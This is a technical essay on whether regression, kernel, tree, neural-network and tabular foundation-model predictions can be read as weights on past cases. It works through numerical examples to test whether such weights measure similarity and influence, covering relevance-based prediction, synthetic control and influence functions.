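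For a very small change in the outcome, the network's prediction changes by 0.48 per unit. Half of that change comes through the hidden feature, which the ridge regression leaves out. The ridge weight is still too large, because it also counts the part of the prediction that comes from the starting parameters as part of the outcome's effect. The network would predict 0.64 even if the outcome were 0. Longer training normally reduces the effect of the starting parameters, so the example exaggerates this error.

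The effect of past outcomes on the hidden features is more serious for an explanation, because it determines which differences between cases the network treats as important. Training on the inflation of the 1970s could lead a network to build a feature from oil prices and interest rates. A later forecast might rely heavily on that feature and still give the 1970s little weight. Holding the splits of a tree constant hides the same kind of effect.

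### Approximate weights for networks

The response of 0.48 is a derivative, and any model whose predictions vary smoothly with the outcomes has one for each past case. Geertsema and Lu propose using these derivatives where exact weights don't exist. If the trained parameters minimise a smooth loss, an analyst can calculate the derivatives without retraining:

J = −GH⁻¹C

C measures how a change in each outcome shifts the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. H is the curvature of the loss, and its inverse gives the parameter changes that bring the slope back to zero. G converts those changes into changes in the predictions. For ridge regression, the formula gives exactly the usual weights. (Influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a case, use the same curvature matrix.)

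The formula requires a minimum where the loss function curves upwards in every direction, and a network that stops training early may not be at one. Multiplying each derivative by its outcome and adding the results also may not give the prediction. In the tiny network, the derivative of 0.48 times the outcome of 2 is 0.96, but the prediction is 1.44. Geertsema and Lu did not test how accurate the derivatives are for networks.

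*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) approximates the training process instead. A network learns in many steps, each of which slightly changes its prediction for a new case. If a step is small, this change is nearly linear in the parameter changes, which under squared-error loss are linear in the current residuals. Each past case used in the step therefore contributes its residual multiplied by a measure of its similarity to the new case, called the tangent kernel. The kernel is the inner product of two lists, one for the past case and one for the new case, of how much the prediction responds to each parameter. Adding up all the steps gives a weighted sum of the past outcomes plus a constant that comes from the untrained network.

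In the tiny network, this approximation gives 0.6 + 0.4y, or 1.40 for an outcome of 2. The three approaches divide the same prediction differently:

| Method | Weight | Constant | Prediction for y = 2 | Change if y rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer ridge | 0.72 | 0 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Derivative | 0.48 | none | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Telescoping | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Retrained network | | | 1.44 | 0.52 |

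The last-layer method alone reproduces the prediction, yet it is the furthest off on the effect of a different outcome.

The telescoping error depends on step size. Reducing the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.02 reduces the error from 0.04 to 0.0004. Jeffares and colleagues found a similar pattern in a three-layer network trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s using 1,000 images. At small learning rates the error was negligible, and orders of magnitude smaller than when they approximated all of training in one step. The method requires computing how the prediction for every past and new case responds to every parameter at each step, which is probably impractical for very large networks. Its weights are also adaptive, because after the first step these responses depend on parameters that the outcomes have already changed.

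Jeffares and colleagues used the weights to study networks of increasing size that distinguished cats from dogs in pictures. Once a network was large enough to fit all the past outcomes, making it larger reduced the sum of squared weights for new cases, while the sum for past cases kept rising. Forests show the same difference between new and past cases.

The telescoping formula has the same form as boosting, with the tangent kernel in place of shared leaves. Unlike the weights within a tree, tangent kernel values can be any size. When the researchers increased the share of unusual cases in the housing test data, the network's kernel values became more extreme and its accuracy fell faster than that of boosted trees. This may be related to the unusually large sum of the network's weights in the 2020 inflation forecast, although those weights came from the last-layer method.

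Representer points, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2018, apply the representer theorem to a network's last layer. As Geertsema and Lu explain, the method needs a squared penalty on the last layer's parameters and training that has reached a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero. The last layer's output is then an exact sum over past cases, like the sum over residuals in ridge regression but with hidden features instead of predictors. The method also works with log-loss, where the sum gives the output before it is converted to a probability. But it gives no weights on the outcomes, and it takes the trained hidden features as given.

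Another option is to fit a kernel model that imitates the original model and explain the imitation. Boosted trees can be used to test this approach because their exact weights are known. Geertsema and Lu tested TREX, which builds a kernel imitation of boosted trees, by changing past outcomes in 20 datasets while holding the trees constant. The correlation between the changes in predictions TREX implied and the actual changes averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.98. A neural network has no exact weights to check against, so a poor imitation would be harder to detect.

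### Networks that predict by weighted averaging

Designers can avoid these approximations by making the network predict with a weighted average. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) replaces only the final step of an ordinary classifier. The network turns each case into a short list of numbers, and a Gaussian kernel converts the distance between two lists into a similarity. The probability of each category is the Nadaraya-Watson estimate, an average of past outcomes weighted by similarity, so the weights reproduce it exactly.

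The kernel's bandwidth stays fixed during training, and the network adjusts the distances. Comparing every case with all the others at each step would be slow, so Card and colleagues predict each case from the others in a small random batch. After training, the model predicts from the full set. On eight of nine datasets of tables, images and text, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of an ordinary network of the same size. On the ninth, it was 76.0%, compared with 77.4% for the ordinary network. Each pass through the data took about 50% longer.

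Weights that sum to one may not show that no past case resembles the new one. Card and colleagues therefore also use the raw similarities, before dividing them by their total. In a model that classifies pictures of clothing, a pair of wide-legged trousers had low similarity even to its nearest neighbours, because most trousers in the data had narrow legs. The prediction was correct, but the low similarities indicated that it had little support.

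The ten nearest cases alone gave the same category as the full model for 93% to 99% of new cases on six datasets, and for 77% to 90% on the other three. Guaranteeing the same category usually took a substantial share of the past cases. The weights are still adaptive, because training on the outcomes shaped the features that determine the distances. Card and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to explain why the model weights the cases as it does.

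### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are transformers trained in advance on many datasets, often synthetic ones. To get a prediction, a user gives the model a table of past cases with their outcomes, and the new case. The model's parameters don't change. *TabPFN* (2025), an explanation for statisticians, interprets the predictions as approximate Bayesian inference. On that view, the outcomes help identify the kind of relation that produced the data, so changing one outcome could change the weights of all the cases.

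In *The Standardization Trap*, Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026) tested whether this happens in five such models, including two versions of TabPFN. Ordinary derivatives can mislead in this test because the software rescales the outcomes to a fixed mean and spread before passing them to the network. A network could contain a term that is zero for all rescaled outcomes but has a nonzero derivative. The weights would then appear to change even if fixed weights explained every prediction. The researchers therefore designed measures that depend only on predictions for properly rescaled outcomes.

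They ruled out fixed weights for all five models on all four datasets. Changing one outcome must also change the effect of others, because on average 63% of the measured departure from fixed weights could not come from transforming each outcome separately, for instance by limiting extreme values, and then adding up the results. On two of the datasets, this share was at least 29% for every prediction they tested from the trained models and at most 3.4% for untrained copies, which suggests that the models learn this behaviour in training.

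Ending a model with a weighted average does not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues cite a version of the TabICL model that Miftachov and colleagues designed to end in a kernel average. Its kernel compares features that the model has already computed from both the predictors and the outcomes, so the weights depend on the outcomes. Fixed weights can still be a useful approximation. When Nguyen and colleagues drew new outcomes from the same underlying relation, fixed weights fitted to a model's predictions explained a median of 72% of the variation in those predictions.

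Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, use an approach close to the last-layer method for tabular classifiers. They extract the model's internal features, hold them fixed, and fit a ridge regression to the categories. They multiply each past case's ridge weight by the agreement between its residuals and those of the case being predicted. The resulting score estimates the past case's effect on the prediction error, so the scores do not add up to the prediction.

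Holding the features fixed seems reasonable when the table is large. With 4,096 past cases, removing one changed the features by about 0.5%. The ridge regression is a rougher substitute for the rest of the model. Across 38 datasets, Benihaddadene and colleagues compared their scores with the effects of actually removing cases from TabICL's table. The average rank correlation was 0.67 for scores of a case's effect on its own error, but only 0.33 for scores of its effect on other cases.

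## Do the weights measure similarity between cases?

The second premise is that a past case's weight measures how similar that case is to the new one. We can test this without an agreed definition of similarity, because no past case can be more similar to the new case than one with the same predictor values. If the premise is true, no other past case should have a larger weight than that one.

Least squares fails this test. For a prediction at x = 3 in the five-case example, the identical past case has a weight of 0.22. The case at x = 2 has 0.24, and the case at x = 1, which is further away, has 0.26. The kernel average with a bandwidth of 2 passes, with 0.296 for the identical case and 0.180 for the case at x = 1. A random forest also passes if every tree uses all the cases, because two identical cases share a leaf in every tree.

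Ridge regression reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. With λ = 50, the cases at x = 3 and x = 1 have weights of 0.21 and 0.23. The last-layer weights for neural networks come from a ridge regression on hidden features, so they can fail to measure similarity in the same way.

This happens because the weight formula multiplies the new case's distance from the mean by the past case's. On the new case's side of the mean, this product keeps growing as past cases get farther from the mean, even beyond the new case. With one predictor, the largest weight therefore always goes to the most extreme past case on that side. That is the case at x = 1 for any new case below the mean of 4, and the case at x = 10 for any new case above it, even one at 4.1.

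This makes sense for fitting a line. If the relation is straight, it has the same slope everywhere, and we can estimate that slope most precisely from cases far from the mean. Suppose we estimated the slope by drawing a line from a single case to the point of averages. An error of 1 in the outcome would change the estimate by 1 if the case were at x = 3, but by only a third if it were at x = 1.

A prediction at x = 3 could also use only the identical case, but it would then include all the random error in that case's outcome. The squared weights would sum to 1, compared with 0.22 for least squares. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta proved that least squares finds the most even weights that sum to one and make the weighted average of the past cases' predictors equal the new case's predictors. Neither condition requires the individual cases to resemble the new one.

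### Separating similarity from size

Goulet Coulombe acknowledges that the weights combine two things. In the rescaled space where least squares takes inner products, each weight is the length of the new case, times the length of the past case, times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when two cases point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A past case's length is the square root of its leverage. At x₀ = 3 the new case has a length of 0.47, and the past cases have these values:

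| x | Length | Cosine | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The cosines behave much more like similarities, with the identical case first and its two neighbours next. But if we divide them by their total and use them as weights, the result is 12.87 instead of the prediction of 12.94. In this example, the same numbers can't give an analyst both an exact sum and a sensible ranking of similarity.

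Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest normalising the weights when comparing forecasts made at different dates, because the length of the new case varies by date. This divides every weight in a forecast by the same number, so the case at x = 1 still outranks the identical case.

The premise refers to similarity "by the standard of comparison built into the fitted model", and a defender could reply that for least squares this standard is the inner product, which would make the premise true by definition. But by that standard a case at x = 1 is more similar to a case at x = 3 than to itself, which is not what an analyst will understand by "similar".

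### Relevance as similarity plus unusualness

Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2023), in *Relevance-Based Prediction*, accept that the weights measure more than similarity. They call the additional part informativeness, meaning how unusual a case is compared with the average. Their measure of a past case's relevance is

relevance = similarity + ½ × (unusualness of the past case + unusualness of the new case)

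With one predictor, unusualness is a case's squared distance from the mean divided by the variance of the predictor. Similarity is minus half the squared distance between the two cases, also divided by the variance. With several predictors, both use the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations among the predictors. The weight of case i, with relevance rᵢ, among N past cases is then

wᵢ = 1/N + rᵢ/(N − 1)

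In the five-case example the variance is 50/4 = 12.5. For a new case at x = 3, the formula gives:

| x | Similarity | Half the past case's unusualness | Half the new case's unusualness | Relevance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.16 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 2 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 4 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −1.96 | 1.44 | 0.04 | −0.48 | 0.08 |

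The weights match the least-squares weights exactly. The case at x = 1 loses 0.16 because it is two units from the new case, but its unusualness adds 0.32 more than the identical case's does. The new case's own unusualness adds the same amount to every row, so it does not change the differences between past cases. Czasonis and colleagues include it so that the relevances sum to zero.

The match follows from school algebra. If a and b are the distances of the past case and the new case from the mean, then

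−½(a − b)² + ½a² + ½b² = ab

The left side is relevance before dividing by the variance, and the right side is the product in the ordinary regression weight. Relevance is therefore one way to write that product. Another is ½(a + b)² − ½a² − ½b², where a + b is the distance between the past case and the new case's mirror image, the point equally far from the mean on the other side. For the case at x = 1 this gives 0.64 − 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.24, the same relevance as before. But here relevance is distance from the mirror image minus the unusualness of both cases. We therefore can't conclude from the algebra alone that unusual cases deserve extra weight, because an equally correct version subtracts unusualness.

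Czasonis and colleagues give further reasons for their version. They argue from the central limit theorem that the normal distribution is a natural starting point. In information theory, the information in an event is minus the logarithm of its probability. For a normal distribution, this information increases with the Mahalanobis distance from the average. They also point out that relevance weights reproduce least squares, so Gauss's justification for least squares applies to the weights too.

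Information in this sense measures how surprising a case's predictors are, not how well its outcome helps to predict another outcome, which depends on how outcomes relate to predictors. An extreme case is a good guide to other cases if the relation is a straight line and the errors are equally large everywhere, but it may be a poor guide if extreme conditions follow different rules. Gauss's argument also assumes a linear relation. Reading the weights as relevance is therefore justified for someone who already accepts the linear model, but it gives no independent reason to accept that model.

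Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington have a commercial interest in the method. Czasonis and Turkington work at State Street Associates, which supplies research to institutional investors, and Kritzman heads the investment firm Windham Capital Management and teaches at MIT. Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, *This new forecasting model is better than machine learning, researchers say*, promotes the method and quotes Kritzman as saying that "unusual events contain more information than common events". He compares them to controlled experiments in which relationships "shine through". The comparison fits only events that change the predictors a great deal without also changing the relationships.

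### Partial sample regression and fit

Relevance becomes more than a new name when Czasonis and colleagues use it to choose cases. Their partial sample regression keeps the past cases whose relevance is above a threshold and censors the rest. If it keeps n of the N cases, the weights are

wᵢ = 1/N + c/(n − 1) × (δᵢrᵢ − (n/N)r̄)

Here δᵢ is 1 for a kept case and 0 for a censored case, and r̄ is the average relevance of the kept cases. The factor c, which corrects the scale, is the average squared relevance of all cases divided by that of the kept cases, where the averages use divisors of N − 1 and n − 1, respectively.

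Suppose we keep the three most relevant cases for the prediction at x = 3, which are those at x = 1, 2 and 3. Then c is 1.79, and the five weights are 0.33, 0.26, 0.19, 0.11 and 0.11, which give a prediction of 12.79. The two censored cases still have weights because the prediction starts from the average of all the outcomes. Selecting by relevance has moved the weights further from similarity, since the identical case has dropped to 0.19, below an equal share of 0.20, while the case at x = 1 has risen to 0.33.

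An example by Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2024), in *The Virtue of Transparency*, shows the same pattern. It has 16 evenly spaced cases from x = −7.5 to x = 7.5, with high outcomes at both ends and low ones in the middle. For a new case at −5.5, they keep the more relevant half of the cases. The identical case has a weight of 19%, the case at −6.5 has 23%, and the case at −7.5 has 27%. (The scale factor in the 2023 formula would give 18% for the identical case and 24% for the one at −7.5, so the order is the same.)

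The method chooses the threshold using fit, the squared correlation between the weights and the past outcomes. High fit means that the weights correlate strongly with the outcomes, positively or negatively. In the five-case example, fit at x = 3 is 0.97 with all five cases and 0.73 with three, so the method would keep all five. This is reasonable because the data lie close to a straight line. Where the relation curves, a smaller sample may have higher fit.

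Czasonis and colleagues also use fit to choose predictors. The 2024 paper averages the predictions from many combinations of cases and predictors, giving more weight to the combinations that score better on an adjusted version of fit. Relevance doesn't depend on the outcomes, but fit does, so the final weights are adaptive once fit selects the cases or the predictors.

The authors recommend fit as a guide to how much confidence a prediction deserves. In an ordinary regression, a suitably weighted average of fit over all the past cases equals R-squared, the usual measure of how well a model explains its data. But fit stays the same when a new case moves further from the mean in the same direction, because the move enlarges the differences among the weights without changing their correlation with the outcomes. The five-case line has a fit of 0.97 at both x = 8 and x = 100, although the sum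 of the squared weights rises from 0.52 to 184.52. Fit therefore does not show that the second prediction lies far outside the data.

The evidence that the method predicts well comes from simulations. In the 2023 paper, the data switched between two regimes with different relevant predictors, and the outcomes contained no random noise. Over 50 test cases, the correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.89, compared with 0.54 for linear regression. Errors also tended to be smaller when fit was higher, with a correlation of −0.43. In two noisier simulations in the 2024 paper, predictions correlated with outcomes at 0.57 and 0.59, compared with 0.25 and 0.30 for linear regression. Czasonis and colleagues caution that the advantage may be specific to these simulations.

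None of these results shows that relevance selects cases better than similarity does. The 2023 simulation includes no comparison with a nearest-neighbour or kernel method, and the later ones combine selection by relevance and by similarity in a single average. The 2024 paper recommends considering selection by similarity where unusual cases "do not extrapolate reliably to other circumstances", but it still weights the remaining cases by relevance.

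### What a negative weight means

People often interpret a negative weight to mean that the past case is the opposite of the new one. For example, if the economy is now in a slump, a linear model can treat high growth during a past boom as evidence for low growth now.

For a straight line, this mirroring is exact. The past case at x = 1 lies 3 below the mean of x and has an outcome 4 below the mean outcome. Reflecting it through the point of averages gives an imaginary case at x = 7 with an outcome of 18. When we measure outcomes from their mean, the weights for a prediction at x = 8 are −0.24 for the real case and +0.24 for the imaginary one. Multiplying these weights by the outcomes, −4 and +4, gives 0.96 in both cases. In least squares, a low outcome on one side of the mean therefore has the same effect on the prediction as a correspondingly high outcome on the other.

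The sign of an ordinary weight doesn't always show this mirroring, because each weight also includes an equal share of 1/N. At x = 8, least squares mirrors the cases at x = 1, 2 and 3, but only the case at x = 1 has a negative weight. More data doesn't change this, because the equal share and the rest of the weight shrink at the same rate as cases are added. If the new case is one standard deviation above the mean, only past cases more than about one standard deviation below the mean have negative weights.

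Mirroring assumes that opposite conditions have opposite effects. The 16 cases in the 2024 example violate this assumption. Both variables have a mean of zero, so mirroring turns the case at x = −7.5 with an outcome of 3.50 into an imaginary case at x = 7.5 with an outcome of −3.50, but the real outcome at 7.5 was 6.16. Partial sample regression is meant for this kind of asymmetry. For a new case at x = 6.5, it shrinks the weight of the case at −7.5 from about −8% to −2%.

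Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compare negative weights to short selling, in which an investor borrows a share and sells it, hoping its price will fall. A model with negative weights in effect borrows a mirrored outcome that may never have occurred. In their example, inflation fell sharply in 2008 after an oil shock and a contraction, so a model that mirrors 2008 could predict implausibly high inflation during a rapid economic recovery. They therefore recommend monitoring the sum of the negative weights in each forecast. When opposite conditions do lead to opposite outcomes, mirroring lets the model use the same past case for more than one kind of prediction.

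Extrapolating beyond the range of the past cases requires at least one negative least-squares weight, because the weighted average of the past x values must equal the new case's x. Negative weights can also occur within that range. The five cases run from x = 1 to x = 10, but all five weights are non-negative only for new cases between about 2.33 and 7.33.

In more flexible models, a negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that a past case is the opposite of the new one. The 2024 paper applies 1,000 random wave-shaped functions to the 16 x values and condenses the results into principal components. For a new case at x = 5.5, a regression on ten components gives the cases at 3.5 and 7.5 weights of −11% and −17%, though both are two units away, while the case at −7.5, 13 units away, has a weight of 2%. Kernel ridge regression can also give near neighbours negative weights, which correct for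 overlap among the past cases.

### A person with a weight of minus one

Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression*, illustrate the problem with people. A weight of one half means a person counts half as much as in the sample, and a weight of zero removes the person. They ask what a weight of −1 could mean, and in their diagrams they draw people with negative weights upside down.

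Their example uses simulated data on a health insurance plan intended to reduce spending. The 100 people who joined the plan had an average income of $27,200, while the 200 who did not join averaged $44,400. To estimate the plan's effect, an analyst can fit a regression to the people who did not join and use it to predict what those who joined would have spent without the plan. The regression gives a large negative weight to one person outside the plan with an income of $264,000, because that income is far above the average for people outside the plan, while those who joined had incomes below it on average.

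The resulting estimate is that the plan raised spending by $309 a person. A more common regression, which includes everyone and adds an indicator for joining the plan, estimates an increase of $147. A method that doesn't allow negative weights gives the high-income person a weight of zero and estimates a reduction of $967. Two methods that match similar people estimate reductions of $1,124 and $999.

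The example shows that one very dissimilar person can have a large weight and may help to reverse a conclusion, but not that negative weights always cause harm. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta point out that extrapolation is harmless in large samples if the linear model is correct, and that a careful analyst might have removed this person beforehand. Such cases are harder to spot when there are many predictors.

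### Synthetic control

Synthetic control, which Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller developed from earlier work by Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal, does not allow negative weights. It estimates the effect of an event on one place by comparing that place with a weighted average of other places. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) describes the original application, a study of how terrorism affected the Basque Country. Researchers weighted other Spanish regions so that their average matched the Basque Country in the years before the terrorism began. They then used the average in later years to estimate what would have happened without the terrorism.

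Synthetic control weights must be non-negative and sum to one, and usually only a few are above zero. *An alternative to synthetic control for models with many covariates under sparsity* (2020) gives the maximum number of positive weights as one more than the number of characteristics to match. An analyst can therefore list the places that make up the comparison, and the estimate cannot fall outside the range of their outcomes.

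For a new case at x = 12, outside the range of the five cases, least squares gives weights of −0.28, −0.12, 0.04, 0.20 and 1.16 and predicts 22.48. These weights give an average x of exactly 12. Under the same restrictions as before, that the weights be non-negative and sum to one, no set of weights can do this. The closest match puts all the weight on the case at x = 10 and predicts 20. The remaining gap of two units in x is evidence that the data contain no adequate comparison, and the least-squares weights hide it by matching x = 12 exactly.

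*The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) notes that ruling out negative weights may worsen the fit for a place at the extreme end of the distribution. In *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods*, Doudchenko and Imbens (2016) propose a version that allows negative weights and adds a constant difference between the places. According to *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, proposed improvements have not always outperformed the original method, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

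Non-negative weights still don't measure similarity. For a new case at x = 8, weights of 1/3 on x = 4 and 2/3 on x = 10 give an average of exactly 8, but so do weights of 2/9 on x = 1 and 7/9 on x = 10. The case at x = 1 is useful in the second set because it balances the case at x = 10, even though it is the least similar of the five. Synthetic control, like least squares, aims to make the weighted average resemble the new case.

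The weights can therefore surprise people. In a well-known study of California's tobacco control programme, Utah and Nevada had the largest weights. Connecticut, which might seem culturally closer to California, had the smallest weight of the states in the comparison. *A L-infinity Norm Synthetic Control Approach* (2025) cites this example and attributes such patterns to "algorithmic constraints rather than substantive similarity".

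### Similarity to a model and similarity to a person

Connecticut is also surprising because people and models compare cases differently. A model can use only the predictors it has, and it combines them by a fixed rule. A person may consider culture, politics or the cause of a crisis, and may give each more or less importance depending on the question.

Mahalanobis distance and a person's judgment of similarity can disagree even when both use the same predictors. Suppose inflation and interest rates have a correlation of 0.9, and both are now one standard deviation above average. In past quarter A, both were two standard deviations above average. In past quarter B, inflation was two standard deviations above average but interest rates were average. Each quarter differs from the present by one standard deviation on each predictor, so someone who compares the predictors one by one would call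 the quarters equally similar to the present. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.05 for A and 20 for B, because high inflation rarely occurs with average interest rates.

An economist might well agree that B is the worse comparison, but the regression weights don't follow this distance either. B has a relevance of 1.05, exactly the same as a quarter identical to the present, so it gets the same weight. B is very different from the present by the model's own measure of distance, with a similarity of −10, but half its unusualness adds 10.53 and the present quarter's unusualness adds another 0.53.

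This matters when an analyst explains a forecast by pointing to the past quarters with large weights. A past quarter may get a large weight because it resembles the present one, because it was extreme in the same direction, or both. To find out which, the analyst can report the distance between the two quarters alongside the weight. The distance would show that B is a poor match. Judging whether the distance captures the differences that matter takes knowledge of economics.

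### When similarity comes first

In *Empirical Similarity* (2006), Itzhak Gilboa, Offer Lieberman and David Schmeidler built a theory on the similarity-weighted average. They consider someone who must estimate a quantity from past cases, and set out conditions on how that person ranks possible estimates as the set of cases changes. They prove that anyone who meets these conditions estimates the quantity by averaging past outcomes, with weights proportional to similarity. The conditions don't determine how to measure similarity, so they estimate the similarity measure from data.

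Suppose similarity falls exponentially with squared distance, and each predictor's squared difference is multiplied by its own coefficient. A buyer is valuing a house that differs from house A only by one room and from house B only by one kilometre in location. If the coefficients are 0.1 for rooms and 1 for kilometres, the similarities are exp(−0.1) = 0.90 and exp(−1) = 0.37. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.71 and 0.29. The weights are adaptive because the analyst chooses the coefficients that best account for past prices.

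Statisticians use a kernel average to approximate an unknown relation between predictors and outcomes, without supposing that the past outcomes produced the new one. The theory of empirical similarity uses the same formula, but there the average can describe how the outcome arises. If sellers set prices by looking at what similar houses sold for, past prices help to produce new ones, and the weights describe part of that process. The second premise is then a claim about how people behave, which data can contradict.

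The assumption also limits what can be predicted. In the five-case example, suppose only the first four cases had occurred and the new case was at x = 10. Any similarity-weighted average would predict at most 15, the highest outcome so far. A straight line fitted to the four cases would give negative weights to the cases at x = 1 and x = 2 and predict 24.5. The actual outcome was 20, roughly midway between 15 and 24.5.

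## The difference between a case's weight and its influence

The third premise is that a past case's weight measures how much that case drives the prediction. "Drives" could mean the share of the weighted sum that the case supplies, the effect of changing its outcome, or the case's influence, which is the effect of removing it and refitting the model.

In the five-case example, these readings differ widely for the case at x = 10. The least-squares prediction at x = 8 is 18.24, and this case contributes 0.68 × 20 = 13.60 of it. Raising its outcome from 20 to 21 raises the prediction by 0.68. Removing the case raises the prediction to 21.30, even though its outcome is the highest of the five. Someone who knew only that the case contributed three quarters of the prediction would probably expect removing it to lower the prediction.

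The prediction rises because the other four cases lie close to a steeper line, y = 8.5 + 1.6x, which reaches 24.5 at x = 10. The case's actual outcome of 20 is far above average but below that line, so including the case pulls the right end of the fitted line down.

A case's weight is the amount the prediction changes when that case's outcome rises by one unit. The third premise holds if "drives" means this effect, although for adaptive weights it holds only with the structure fixed. It fails if "drives" means the case's share of the sum or the effect of removing the case. An economist who expects the statistical office to revise an old inflation figure needs the effect of changing an outcome, but one who doubts that a pandemic quarter belongs in the sample needs the effect of removing it, which the weight doesn't give.

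### Contributions depend on the zero point

A contribution is a weight times an outcome, so it depends on where zero is on the outcome scale. Subtracting the same number from every outcome leaves the least-squares weights unchanged but changes every contribution whose weight isn't zero. The table uses four different reference points for the outcomes.

| Reference | Contribution of x = 4 | Contribution of x = 10 | Sum over all five cases | Share of x = 10 |
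|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 13.60 | 18.24 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 6.80 | 8.24 | 83% |
| 14 (the mean) | 0.20 | 4.08 | 4.24 | 96% |
| 20 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.76 | 0% |

Each contribution is the amount by which the prediction would fall if that case's outcome had equaled the reference. The 13.60 is therefore the fall if the outcome had been zero instead of 20, and zero is far from any outcome in the data. With a reference of 20, this case contributes nothing, even though it has by far the largest weight.

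Changing only the size of the unit, for example from dollars to euros, leaves each case's share of the prediction the same. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit can alter the shares because it also moves the zero point. A past day at 0°C contributes nothing to a temperature forecast in Celsius, but 32 times its weight to one in Fahrenheit.

Measuring from the mean, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues do, shows which periods pull a forecast away from the average. This is sensible, but a central bank with a 2% inflation target might prefer to measure from the target. Suppose average inflation in the sample was 4%, and a past quarter with 2% inflation has a weight of 0.3. That quarter lowers the forecast by 0.6 percentage points when measured from the mean but contributes nothing when measured from the target.

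If the weights sum to one, the contributions always add up to the prediction minus the reference, so an analyst can change the reference after fitting. Otherwise, there is a remainder that can't be attributed to any past case, and its size also depends on the reference.

### The effect of removing a case

We can calculate the effect of removing a case without refitting the model. Removing the case at x = 10 has the same effect on every prediction as changing its outcome to 24.5, the value that the other four cases predict for it. The line fitted to those four minimises their squared errors and passes through the changed point, so it is also the least-squares line for all five. The case has a weight of 0.68 in the prediction at x = 8, so raising its outcome by 4.5 raises that prediction by 0.68 × 4.5 = 3.06.

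We don't need to refit the line to find the 24.5 either. Let d be the case's outcome minus the value that the other cases predict for it, which is −4.5 here. Replacing the outcome y with y − d changes the case's own fitted value from ŷ to ŷ − hd, where h is its leverage. The line now passes through the replaced point, so ŷ − hd = y − d. Rearranging gives d = e/(1 − h), where e is the residual, y − ŷ. For any case i, the result is

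prediction without case i = prediction − wᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

The case at x = 10 has a leverage of 0.92 and a fitted value of 20.36, so its residual is −0.36. The formula gives 18.24 − 0.68 × (−0.36)/0.08 = 18.24 + 3.06 = 21.30, the same value that refitting gives.

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the equivalent formula for the coefficients, which requires the leverage to be below 1. It also recommends e/(1 − h) over the ordinary residual as a measure of how well a model predicts, because calculating e/(1 − h) imitates predicting a future case. At x = 10 the ordinary residual is 0.36, but a model fitted without that case would have been wrong by 4.5.

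The formula gives the following results for the five cases:

| x | Weight | Contribution | Residual | Leverage | Change in prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.40 | −0.82 | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.56 | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 13.60 | −0.36 | 0.92 | +3.06 |

The case at x = 3 contributes 1.56 to the prediction, but removing it barely changes the prediction because its outcome is close to what the other cases imply. If the outcome at x = 10 had been 24.5, that case would still have had a weight of 0.68 and would have contributed 16.66, but removing it would have had no effect.

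*Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves the removal formula for ridge regression with a fixed penalty, using the ridge residuals and leverages. With λ = 50, the case at x = 10 has a weight of 0.44, a leverage of 0.56 and a residual of 2.82. The penalty flattens the line so much that it passes below the case's outcome of 20, so the case pulls the line up, and removing it lowers the prediction from 16.12 to 13.30. Without the penalty, removing the case raises the prediction, even though its weight is still positive.

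Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta derive a similar formula for regression estimates of treatment effects. They warn that a large weight alone doesn't make a person influential, and recommend plotting each person's influence. *lmw* (2023), which describes software for computing regression weights, provides such a plot and mentions the common worry that a few people may dominate an estimate, particularly when the outcome is something like earnings.

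### Influence functions

Most machine-learning models have no exact removal formula, and retraining them once for each past case would take too long. Influence functions approximate the effect of removal instead. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from earlier work in statistics. Each past case counts once in the total error that the model minimises, and an influence function gives the rate at which the fitted model changes when one case counts slightly more or less. Removing a case changes its count from one to zero, so multiplying the rate by −1 estimates the effect of removal.

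For a least-squares prediction, the estimated change is −wᵢeᵢ, which is the removal formula without the division by 1 − hᵢ. At x = 10 this is 0.24, but the true change is 3.06. The estimate is poor because the effect isn't proportional to how much the case counts. If the case counts half as much, the prediction rises by only 0.23, to 18.47. Removing it entirely raises the prediction by another 2.83, because the line then has less to hold it down at the right end.

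Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose restoring the missing division. This makes the estimate exact for a single case in least squares. In logistic regression the estimate is still approximate, and the leverage also depends on the predicted probability. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets of images, emails and sounds and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the past cases. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects of removal, while the rescaled estimates were close to the actual effects.

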